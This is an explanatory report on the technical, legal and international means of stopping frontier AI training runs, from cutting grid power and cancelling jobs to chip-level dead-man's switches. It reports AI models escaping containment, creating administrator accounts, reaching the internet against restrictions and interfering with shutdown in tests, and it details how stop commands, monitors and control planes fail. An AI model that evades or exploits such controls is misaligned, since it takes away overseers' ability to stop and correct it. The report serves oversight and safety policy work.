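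An order to cut the power would face five failure modes, according to the paper, including the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The legal problems are the most serious. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for an emergency in which computers in one place harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI system could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

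A utility can physically open a breaker in minutes, and in a real crisis it might well do so at the government's request, even without legal authority. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might disregard legal obstacles if civilization were threatened, but they argue convincingly that the law would matter in less extreme cases. A utility that cut off a paying customer without legal authority could face large claims for damages, so its lawyers would probably want an order first.

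Texas's SB 6 requires the disconnection equipment but allows its use only in a grid emergency, which supports the paper's conclusion that officials have no quick, lawful way to cut the power.

### What changes at a training site

Colgan and colleagues studied sites where models are in use. They note that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Several of the obstacles are smaller for a training run, but the legal one is not.

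A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts has its own substation, and its utility knows where it is. NERC's draft criteria would put any large computing site that draws at least 20 megawatts at high voltage on a register. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, that is enough for about 25,000 H100-equivalent chips. The register would include every site able to train a leading model by itself, but it would miss most places where a copy of one could run. For example, the eight chips in one of the K2 Team's servers are rated at 5.6 kilowatts in total.

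**Backup power.** Training can stop and resume, so a developer may decide that generators are not worth buying for it. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that its new AI site in Atlanta would have no on-site generation or uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips, because the local grid was reliable enough. Opening the utility's breaker at such a site would stop the training at once.

Other developers are instead building power supplies that are separate from the grid. The wider Texas Panhandle site in the July order includes 933 megawatts of gas turbines, under construction, that will not be connected to the grid. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule could encourage long-lasting batteries and sites that run entirely on their own power. If so, a rule that makes data centers easier to disconnect from the grid would also make some of them harder to shut down. The operator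 of the pipeline that supplies the turbines can still cut off their gas, but an official would again need legal authority to order it.

**Harm to others.** A false alarm at a site used only for training would mostly delay the developer's work. Many campuses also serve customers, however, and opening a breaker at the substation would cut power to both kinds of work. Separate power feeds for the training halls would solve this, and they would be much cheaper to include in the original design than to add later.

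A model still in training has had fewer chances to copy itself than one that has finished training, but its developer may keep checkpoints off-site, as the K2 Team did. These checkpoints would survive a power cut at the cluster.

**Legal authority.** The law on disconnection is the same for a training site, but a court order is more practical because the owner of a campus worth billions of dollars, like the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, can't move the site and has a great deal to lose by disobeying.

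The delay in getting the order could still be too long if the training run were dangerous. Legislators could shorten it by making a cutoff duty a condition of connecting to the grid, as Texas does, or by placing the duty directly on the data center, as the British amendment proposed. Either way, the duty would have to cover the batteries and generators as well as the utility's breaker, and it would have to apply even when there is no shortage of electricity.

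## Stopping a training run through the operator or cloud provider

A training cluster's operators can usually stop a job with one command, without cutting power, but keeping it stopped takes more work. OpenAI had trouble halting its own models twice in 2026 and has since built a central system to halt them.

### Five software routes, from narrow to broad

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches into levels ranging from chips and buildings to the software and networks that let an AI system act. Each level has at least one intervention owner and allows both surgical and blunt actions. On a network, for example, the owner might temporarily block a single address or cut the connections between a great many. A switch's level therefore doesn't determine how much disruption it would cause.

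For a training run on rented machines, the main software routes are roughly these:

| Route | Who can use it | What stops | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the job | The developer, or whoever runs the scheduler | One training run | Submitting the job again |
| Revoke credentials | The developer or the cloud provider, each for the accounts it manages | Anything that needs fresh permission, such as starting a job or opening a checkpoint | Issuing new credentials |
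| Suspend the account | The cloud provider | Potentially everything the customer runs there | Lifting the suspension |
| Power off servers through their management controllers | The company that operates the servers | Every process on those servers | Switching them on and relaunching the job |
| Isolate the network | The company that operates the network | Contact with the outside, or the links between servers | Reconnecting |

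Cancelling the job is the most precise way to stop a training run. The scheduler signals every process in the job to exit, kills any that don't, and releases the machines. Developers cancel jobs whenever they spot a bad setting, so the command is used often.

Revoking credentials, the digital keys that let software use machines and files, can be slower. A running process may not need to present its key again until it opens a file or requests another machine. On Lablup's cluster, where the job saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, a run could have continued for two hours before a save failed. Revocation is more useful for preventing a restart, as the lapsed software licenses on that cluster showed.

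Suspending an account is much less targeted, since it may take down products unrelated to the run. But cloud providers already routinely take machines back from customers. Companies that rent at a discount accept that the provider may reclaim the machines at about two minutes' notice, according to *LiveR* (2026). A developer that has reserved a large cluster would have a different contract, but the provider has much the same technical ability to take the machines back.

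Most data-center servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the rest of the server is off. An administrator can use it to cut the server's power even if the operating system has stopped responding, so it is a good backup for the scheduler. With eight chips to a server, a cluster of 6,144 chips has 768 controllers, so the operator needs a script that contacts them all and reports any that did not respond. Customers who rent machines usually have no access to the controllers.

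Isolating the network can mean blocking the cluster's internet connection, which contains a model but leaves the training running, or cutting the fast internal network, which stops the training because the chips can no longer exchange results. Accidental faults can also stop training this way. In Meta's Llama 3 run, network and communication faults caused about one in eight interruptions, according to figures in *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026).

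A developer that owns its cluster controls all five routes, so an official would have no other company to turn to, except perhaps the one that supplies the building or its electricity.

### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows who is paying, which machines they have rented and for how long. It can also measure electricity use, network traffic and writes to storage. It normally can't see the code, the training data, the loss or what the model produces, because the customer controls the software on the machines and can encrypt the data. Some recent chips can also encrypt their working memory, so that even the company that owns the chips can't read it.

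Rental records alone reveal a good deal about the size of a run. Suppose a provider had rented out a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3, with 16,384 H100 chips, for 54 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the run could have used at most

16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 54 × 86,400 ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That figure is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 1047, and the provider could have worked it out without looking at the customer's software. The method fails if a developer splits a run among several providers, each of which sees only its own share.

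A provider could also try to recognize training from the outside. Early in training, when a model learns to predict text, the chips compute and then exchange results at every step, so power use and network traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Each checkpoint also produces a burst of storage writes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this kind of classification from external measurements among possible data-center controls. Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognize because it involves a lot of inference, which can look like serving customers.

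None of these measurements shows whether a model is dangerous, so a cloud provider will rarely be the first to notice a problem. It is, however, in a good position to stop a training run after someone else reports one.

### One failed machine can halt the whole run

The chips in a large run work in lockstep, so one failure can halt the whole job. If each chip causes an interruption every T hours on average, a job on N chips stops about every T/N hours. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses this relationship in its simulations.

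| Run | Chips | Average time between interruptions | The same rate applied to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 17 minutes |

The Llama 3 row uses Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 78% of them came from hardware. For the Beam row, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 103 recoveries during about 20 days of training.

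The extrapolations agree well with other published figures. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a report of one every 18 minutes. Network links alone could fail this often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of this size would have its first link failure within half an hour.

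In principle, an operator could halt a huge run by disconnecting one server, and might also be able to slow a run by slowing one server. MCCL describes parts that keep working at reduced speed and delay training for thousands of steps. An operator could deliberately slow a server while investigating a run, which resembles the gentler measures in the AI Kill Switch Act.

This fragility may not last, because developers can't afford it at larger scales. In the example that PHOENIX cites, each failure stalls the job for about 10 minutes, and the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes. With failures every 18 minutes, most attempts would fail before reaching the next checkpoint. If failures arrive at random, the average time needed to complete 33 minutes of training is

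(18 + 10) × (e^(33.3/18) − 1) ≈ 150 minutes

The cluster would spend more than three quarters of its time on restarts and lost work. Saving progress more often would help, but engineers are also designing jobs that keep running when machines fail. PHOENIX swaps in replacement hardware without restarting the whole job, *Leto* (2026) recovers on the hardware that survives, and Decoupled DiLoCo divides the work among groups of chips that can keep running independently. Disconnecting one server will barely affect such a run, so a shutdown order should cover the whole job, however its developer has arranged it.

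### How a stopped run comes back

Recovery is now fast. The Beam job took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume after an interruption: 5.5 minutes to detect the failure, clear away the old processes and assign machines, and 4.2 minutes to start the training software. The chips then needed time to return to full speed, so a typical restart lost about an hour in all. Older software could be much slower. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes).

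Operators have good reason to automate all this. Meta kept Llama 3 training more than 90% of the time, and the Chinese company ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, according to The Ghost in the Datacenter. A developer can use the same tools to stop a run on purpose. Beam's developers paused their run for a total of 1.7 days to use the cluster for other work, then resumed it.

Recovery software can undo a shutdown order because it can't distinguish a deliberate stop from an accident unless someone marks the stop as deliberate. *MoFa* (2025) describes how such software picks the smallest repair that will work. It restarts a crashed process on the same machine, moves work away from a faulty server, or relaunches the whole job. If an operator kills one process or powers off one server, the run could be back in ten minutes, and the company would be breaking the order without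 any employee having decided to.

To keep a run stopped, the operator has to first turn off automatic retries, including any separate program that monitors the run and relaunches it. The operator can then cancel the job, stop the machines from accepting it again, and block access to the checkpoints, including copies stored elsewhere. Deleting the checkpoints would be more thorough, but investigators may need them. An idle cluster five minutes after the command is weak evidence that the run will stay stopped, so an inspector should check again after an hour or two.

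A developer who stops a run in an orderly way can save a new checkpoint first and lose almost no progress, which makes it easier to justify stopping early on weak evidence. However, anyone who can open the checkpoint file can resume the run at any time.

### When the command itself fails

Most of these commands pass through the control plane, the software an operator or cloud provider uses to start, stop and configure machines. Cloud engineers generally want machines to keep running if the control plane fails, so that the fault doesn't take down every customer's website. This is a problem for an emergency stop, because the training also continues, and nobody can cancel it in the usual way until engineers have repaired the control plane.

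A control plane that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. This downtime alone would make a stop command fail on about one demand in a thousand, which uses up the entire failure allowance for SIL 3. This estimate holds only if outages and emergencies are unrelated, which is doubtful if the emergency involves an AI system that can attack the control plane.

On July 9, 2025, engineers at OpenAI deployed faulty code to a control plane meant mainly for low-priority work. The control plane also managed some customer services, and searches in ChatGPT failed much more often for about 35 minutes. OpenAI then added safeguards to keep customer services off that control plane. The incident shows that one routine update can affect everything a control plane manages, which could include several apparently separate stop commands. In this case, though, the fault degraded services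 that should have kept running and did not block a shutdown.

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a kill switch as a separate control plane that the model's reasoning cannot override or disable. Power switches inside the building and management controllers on their own network can provide some of this separation, but much less if the same administrator account gives access to all of them.

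### July 2026: ten days to find every copy

The best public record of a developer stopping its own model is OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The first relevant alert came on July 19. Staff stopped the hacking tests soon after they began investigating, but took much longer to shut down the model behind most of the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Ended six sets of processes and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created; blocked outbound traffic from the research environment |
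| July 23 | Reported that they had shut down all work using this family of models, and locked the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference related to the model and others derived from it |
| July 29 | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little use |

The entries for July 23 and July 25 are hard to reconcile, since training a model is surely work that uses it. Perhaps the first report was premature. Either way, the company evidently lacked a complete list of where the model was running. The overlooked checkpoint shows why confirmation matters, since a regulator who had accepted the company's word on July 23 would have been wrong for six days.

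The accounts are more worrying. Until staff had removed them, they could not be sure that they alone controlled the cluster.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. Staff had reviewed each kind of research work separately before letting it resume. The company described "great cost and delays", but the pause shows that a leading developer can stop an important part of its training for weeks when it wants to.

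According to the same post, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behavior. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule is sensible because uncertainty leads to a stop, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act uncertainty would block a federal order. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what is used for the inference it covers. OpenAI believes its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

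### September 2026: the automatic stop that did not happen

A month later the procedure failed. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first question got through, and a staff member responded within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

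Detection worked well here, and the eventual manual stop shows that the run could be stopped, so the failure lay between the alert and that stop. If the alert counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary, as seems reasonable, OpenAI's own rule called for a pause about two hours earlier. A plausible explanation is that whoever acknowledged the alert assumed the automatic stop had worked. An alert that keeps sounding until the job has ended would guard against that.

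OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It planned to resume after checking its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). The company will not resume training the model involved and intends to start a new run instead. This is the strongest form of restart prevention that any developer has announced, but it depends entirely on the company's own decision.

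On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. This documentation resembles the plan Philadelphia Electric had to submit before restarting Peach Bottom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided whether the utility's plan was good enough, but no regulator has that role in AI training.

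### OpenAI's Control Room

In November, OpenAI announced a system that tracks all inference in its research clusters, including the sampling that reinforcement learning depends on. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. At that speed, the September run would have ended before anyone acknowledged the alert, if the monitoring system had sent the command.

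According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay.

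If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. This is a form of dead-man's switch, and it prevents a run from continuing when the command path fails. It also means that a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once. The company is right to accept this risk, since research can be delayed and checkpoints preserve most of the work.

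Control Room can halt reinforcement learning but not the earlier stage of training, and the same is true of an order to stop all inference. To stop the earlier stage, staff would apparently still have to cancel the job in the ordinary way. Control Room also could not stop a copy of the model running on someone else's machines.

OpenAI described its wider precautions on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop of this kind failed in September, so OpenAI has a particular reason to publish evidence that it now works.

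### Autonomous shutdown and the missing drills

OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. As a step toward this, the company's technical report describes plans for software that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. This would help when nobody answers, but in September somebody did answer and the run still continued. A better trigger would be the absence of a decision, even if someone has acknowledged the alert.

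Anthropic has concentrated more on detection, Axios reports. In a test of the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, the monitor faced 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to detect. It missed 20 of them in all 10 trials and caught only eight in all 10. An automatic stop that relied on this monitor would fail on more than half of such attacks, even if the switch itself worked perfectly. Even SIL 1 allows no more than one failure in ten. The monitor would probably do better against less carefully concealed behavior.

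Some companies now sell shutdown tools to businesses that use AI agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The tool follows the same narrow-to-broad progression, but it isn't designed for training runs.

No developer appears to have published the results of timed shutdown drills. OpenAI states a maximum of 35 seconds but gives no figures on how many times it has tried the mechanism or how often the mechanism failed. Testing would take few resources because the mechanism works on individual jobs, so staff could try it on small ones. At 35 seconds each, 3,000 stops would take about 29 hours, plus the time needed to start the jobs. If all of them succeeded, OpenAI could claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence for that part of the chain.

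Such a test would not have caught the September failure, which happened before anyone used the final switch. To catch it, a company would need to run drills like those for hand-operated pipeline valves, at random times and under bad conditions. The company would start each drill with a simulated violation, without warning the staff on duty, and time the response until an independent measurement showed that the job had stopped and stayed stopped.

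## Training runs spread across sites and countries

Developers have begun to spread single training runs over several data centers. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on electricity and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centers. Whether this makes a run harder to stop depends on how often the sites synchronize. If they synchronize at every training step, losing one site interrupts the whole run. If they synchronize only occasionally, the run may continue until every site stops, and the sites may be in different countries.

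### Sites in lockstep

In a tightly coupled run, every site holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. At each step, the sites exchange their results over dedicated fiber, average them and all make the same update. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings in this way, and Nvidia tested the method on a model with 340 billion weights at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Slides by Kryś, Sharma and Egan also list GPT-4.5 as a run that combined several data centers.

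Developers rarely publish how they divide a training run among sites, so the largest multi-site run is hard to identify, but it may well use Microsoft's network. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes sites in different states that can work on one training job, with more sites to follow. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has the computing power of about 769,000 H100 chips, or three quarters of Abilene's. An analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* put Microsoft's contracts for connecting its data centers at more than $10 billion.

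Training runs could be spread much more widely. Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each training step would take about five seconds, and exchanging data between sites would take less than a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it, because long links add points of failure and need permits in several states.

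A training run that operates in lockstep across many sites is as easy to interrupt as a run at one site. In the 23-site design, cutting off one site would stall the other 22 within seconds. But the developer could then drop that site and restart from a checkpoint, losing only about 4% of its computing power.

### Sites that synchronize rarely

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each site train alone for up to about 500 steps before the sites combine their work. Let θ be the shared weights at the last synchronization, and θₘ the weights that site m has reached since. With M sites, the software calculates the average change,

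Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

and uses it to update the shared weights, from which every site continues.

The original version of DiLoCo still waits for every site at each synchronization, so a missing site eventually stalls the run. Google's researchers removed this weakness in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A small central program combines whatever updates have arrived and ignores absent groups of chips. In most of the experiments, it needed an update from only one group to proceed. A group that returns after a long failure copies the current state from another group and resumes training. The method in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require exact global synchronization, so a missed exchange leaves the copies of the model less alike but does not abort the round.

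*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly provide.

Independent groups have trained models over the ordinary internet, but with far less computing power than the leading developers use. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), except the Grok 4 figure, which comes from Epoch AI's article on power.

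| Training run | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Largest completed runs over the internet (models of 8 to 40 billion weights) | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
| Templar, the largest active network found, if it ran for 100 days at its late-2025 speed | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold in California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, a leading model of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The largest completed training runs conducted over the internet used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips.

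That shortage does not apply to a company like Google, which could use the same method across its own data centers. The main technical doubt is the quality of the resulting model. Epoch AI infers from earlier research that going from one site to eight is about as harmful as losing a third of the computing power, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also describes losses that grow with the number of sites. Google's newer version nearly matched ordinary training with eight groups, but on models of at most 9 billion weights. Nobody has publicly shown that it works at the scale of a leading model. If it does, developers will have a good reason to adopt it, since they would lose much less time to hardware failures.

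### A stop order to five sites

Suppose a run uses five equal sites, and each obeys a stop order with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that none obeys is 0.02⁵, or one in about 310 million, so the order is practically certain to interrupt a lockstep run. A run that can continue at a single site ends only if all five stop:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

If a training run spans five sites and each independently fails to shut down one time in 50, a shutdown order would fail to stop the whole run about one time in ten. That failure rate barely qualifies for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. With 23 such sites, the chance of a complete stop falls to 63%. To cut the five-site failure rate to 1%, each site would have to shut down 99.8% of the time when ordered.

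A partial stop is still useful. There is a 99.6% chance that at least four of the five sites would stop. If one kept running, it would continue at about a fifth of the run's former speed, so 20 days of remaining work would take 100. That would give officials time to deal with the last site, provided they notice it is still running.

Real sites are unlikely to fail independently, because a developer usually manages the whole run through one control plane. In Google's system, for example, software called Pathways allocates the machines for every group. If the control plane breaks down, or an attacker or the model takes it over, a shutdown command sent through it fails at every site. In the table, each site's chance of failure stays at 2%, and the share of it that comes from the shared control plane varies.

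| Share of failures due to the control plane | At least one site stops | All five stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost certain | 90.4% |
| Half | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% |

If half the shutdown failures are shared across sites, the chance that no site stops rises from one in 310 million to one in 100. Sharing also makes a complete stop more likely, because when failures coincide, there are fewer occasions when just one site keeps running.

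A central command works best with a separate backup at each site. Suppose the central command halts all five sites 99 times in 100. When it fails, staff at each site can still stop their own machines with probability 0.98, for instance by opening breakers. If all these failures are independent, at least one site keeps running with probability 0.01 × (1 − 0.98^5), or about one time in a thousand.

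Halting the synchronizer alone would not stop the chips from training. In the algorithm Google published, each group of chips trains without waiting for the synchronizer and stops only when the synchronizer's step count reaches the planned total. If the synchronizer were halted, that count would stop rising, so each group would keep training its own copy of the model, and the copies would diverge.

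The sites can also change during a run. In one set of experiments, Google's researchers temporarily expanded a run from four groups of machines to as many as 16, to simulate hardware that is free only at certain hours. For a stop order to reach every site, the developer would have to keep its list of machines current throughout the run.

### Restarting somewhere else

Even if all five sites stop, the developer can resume with one surviving checkpoint and enough spare chips. A checkpoint of 1.3 terabytes, like those on Lablup's cluster, would take about an hour and a half to send over a 2-gigabit link. If the five sites and two backup stores each held a copy, and investigators locked each copy with probability 0.98, they would have an 87% chance of locking all seven.

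In principle, a halted training run could resume on many other chips. According to Epoch AI, the world had computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100 chips in late 2025, and the largest data center held less than 2% of it. Much of the rest was in use, but a nearly finished run needs little more computing. If officials halted a 100-day run on day 90, a single site with a copy of the partly trained model and a fifth of the original computing power could complete the run in 50 days. Finding every copy therefore becomes more important the later a run is stopped.

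### When governments disagree

Microsoft's Atlanta site, like Abilene, involves several companies. The data-center company QTS built the facility, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses them, according to Epoch AI. All three companies are American. If the developer, the cloud provider and the sites were under different governments, each government could directly order only part of a shutdown.

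| Government | Whom it can order | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | The developer | The whole run, if the developer still controls it | Copies that others hold |
| The cloud provider's | The provider | The developer's machines at all of that provider's sites | Sites rented from other providers |
| A site's host country | The site's operator | That site, by cutting power if necessary | Every site abroad |

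The developer's own government is usually best placed to order a shutdown, because one order to the developer can cover sites that the government could never inspect. The AI Kill Switch Act would apparently work this way abroad, since its duties fall on the developer. But a foreign subsidiary might run the sites, and the host government might forbid it to comply. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, leave it to further research whether American companies' foreign subsidiaries and contractors would hamper a US shutdown.

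The training method affects how much power each host country has. In a lockstep run, any host can interrupt training at every site by closing its own, whether for safety or for leverage in a trade dispute. If the run tolerates lost sites, training can continue even if only one host refuses to close its site. A developer worried about political interference would have another reason to choose this more tolerant method, and a government worried about safety would have a reason to restrict it.

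If no central company coordinates a training run, there may be nobody whom a government can order to shut it down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), also by Kryś and colleagues, uses "distributed" only for runs that a central entity coordinates across distant sites. Governments can deal with such a run much as they would with any large company's run. Runs on machines that volunteers contribute over the internet would be harder to stop, although these are still small.

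### Proposals for an international off-switch

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies extinction risks from AI. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They believe companies are on course to build AI far more capable than people without knowing how to control it, and that human extinction is the likely result. They favor an eventual halt that could last decades, but for now they mainly ask governments to prepare the option. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction risk should support this preparation, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models.

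A halt could have three stages: a response to any immediate emergency, a pause of months or years, and a long moratorium. The United States might pause alone at first if its companies were far enough ahead. Otherwise China would have to pause at the same time.

With David Abecassis, Barnett and Scher then listed the measures this would require and rated their technical readiness in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. These are some of the ratings:

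| Measure | Use in a shutdown | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | Shows who has the hardware | High |
| Inspect data centers | Confirms that declared chips are there | High |
| Concentrate chips in registered data centers | Leaves fewer places to monitor and stop | Medium |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the data-center level | Detects or halts forbidden work | High |
| Build location reporting into chips | Helps find chips that have moved | Low |
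| Monitor or restrict consumer hardware | Covers computers outside data centers | Low |

The high rating for data-center controls seems generous if they have to work in an emergency. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026 even though the company wanted it to work. Concentrating chips in fewer sites would help considerably, since at the reliability assumed above, an order to two sites would stop both 96% of the time. But companies are spreading out because large amounts of power are hard to find in one place.

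In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that, despite its name, would mostly prevent large runs from starting. An international body would set a limit on the computation used in training, and governments would enforce it. They prefer this to a limit based on tests of the model because computation is measurable and tests can miss unknown dangers. A compute limit also lets governments act before a dangerous capability appears.

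Under one proposal, a global registry would record the owner and location of every powerful chip, and cloud companies would verify their large customers. Governments would also cap chip production and control exports, and some chips would need a renewable license to keep working. Inspectors could make surprise visits, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries or companies that broke the rules could lose access to firmware updates and chipmaking equipment.

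For a run spread over several providers, the registry and customer checks are the most useful parts, because together they could reveal that one developer is using all the machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that a developer could evade their proposed limit on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller ones. They also acknowledge that DiLoCo's low communication needs undermine their proposal to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors would have to add up a run's computation across all its sites.

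Whoever can halt AI everywhere could use that power to entrench an authoritarian government. Barnett and Scher accept that some risk exists, but they consider a treaty with the same rules for everyone safer than letting one country win a race to superintelligence and impose its own terms. The comparison is reasonable if those are the only choices. Requiring several governments to approve a halt would make abuse harder, but it would also give each of them a veto.

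A mistaken worldwide halt would be far more expensive than a lost hour of training. Barnett and Scher raise the problem of false alarms but don't say how many would be acceptable. They suggest several levels of halt, so officials could start with a short pause or by stopping only a narrow set of activities.

Al Ramiah and colleagues use nuclear inspections as a model, but concede that these did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their plan also assumes political will that they admit may not exist. Barnett and Scher name the UN Security Council as one body that might order a halt, but it could hardly act against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because each has a veto there.

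Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed limit would become too loose. Lowering the limit over time would bring more and more ordinary computers under supervision. Both research groups acknowledge this. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, which would keep the rule current but would not make small clusters easier to find.

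### AI that has left the data centers

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think a dangerous system confined to data centers would be fairly straightforward to shut down. Officials would first have to find the hardware, perhaps by tracing the system's internet addresses. Stricter identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job sites could meanwhile make it harder for the system to rent machines or earn money.

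They are much less confident about shutting down a system that has copied itself to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. Finding all the copies could be "effectively impossible", and they do not know whether a shutdown would be technically feasible. They suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic-pulse weapons, and attacking the infected computers with cyberweapons. Blacking out a region would also cut power to its homes and businesses, and any copy elsewhere would survive. A government would therefore need to know where nearly all the copies were before the damage could be worthwhile.

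## Off-switches built into AI chips

A government that has lost track of a batch of AI chips can't cut their power or order anyone to stop them. Some researchers therefore want to build the off-switch into the chip itself. No AI chip on sale appears to have such a switch. Congress is close to requiring exporters to track their chips, but the lawmaker behind the measure has avoided requiring a way to turn them off.

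### Permission instead of a command

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building a dead-man's switch into AI chips, so that a chip stops unless it keeps receiving fresh permission to run. The more obvious design, a chip that shuts down when it receives an "off" signal, would fail if a smuggler kept the chip offline in a shielded room, where the signal could not reach it. Hiding a chip with a dead-man's switch would not help, because the smuggler would still have to keep applying for permission to use it.

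The design works as follows:

1. A security block, which is a small circuit inside the chip, generates a random number 128 bits long, called a nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the authorizer, which could be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a private key to sign a license for that particular number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
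5. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip is switched on, and falls by one with every operation the block permits.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work until a new license arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from using a license twice. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number would match an old one is about one in 10²⁵. The public key can check signatures but not produce them, so the chip holds no secret that someone could steal to forge licenses. The chip also doesn't need a live connection, because someone could carry the numbers and licenses back and forth on a drive.

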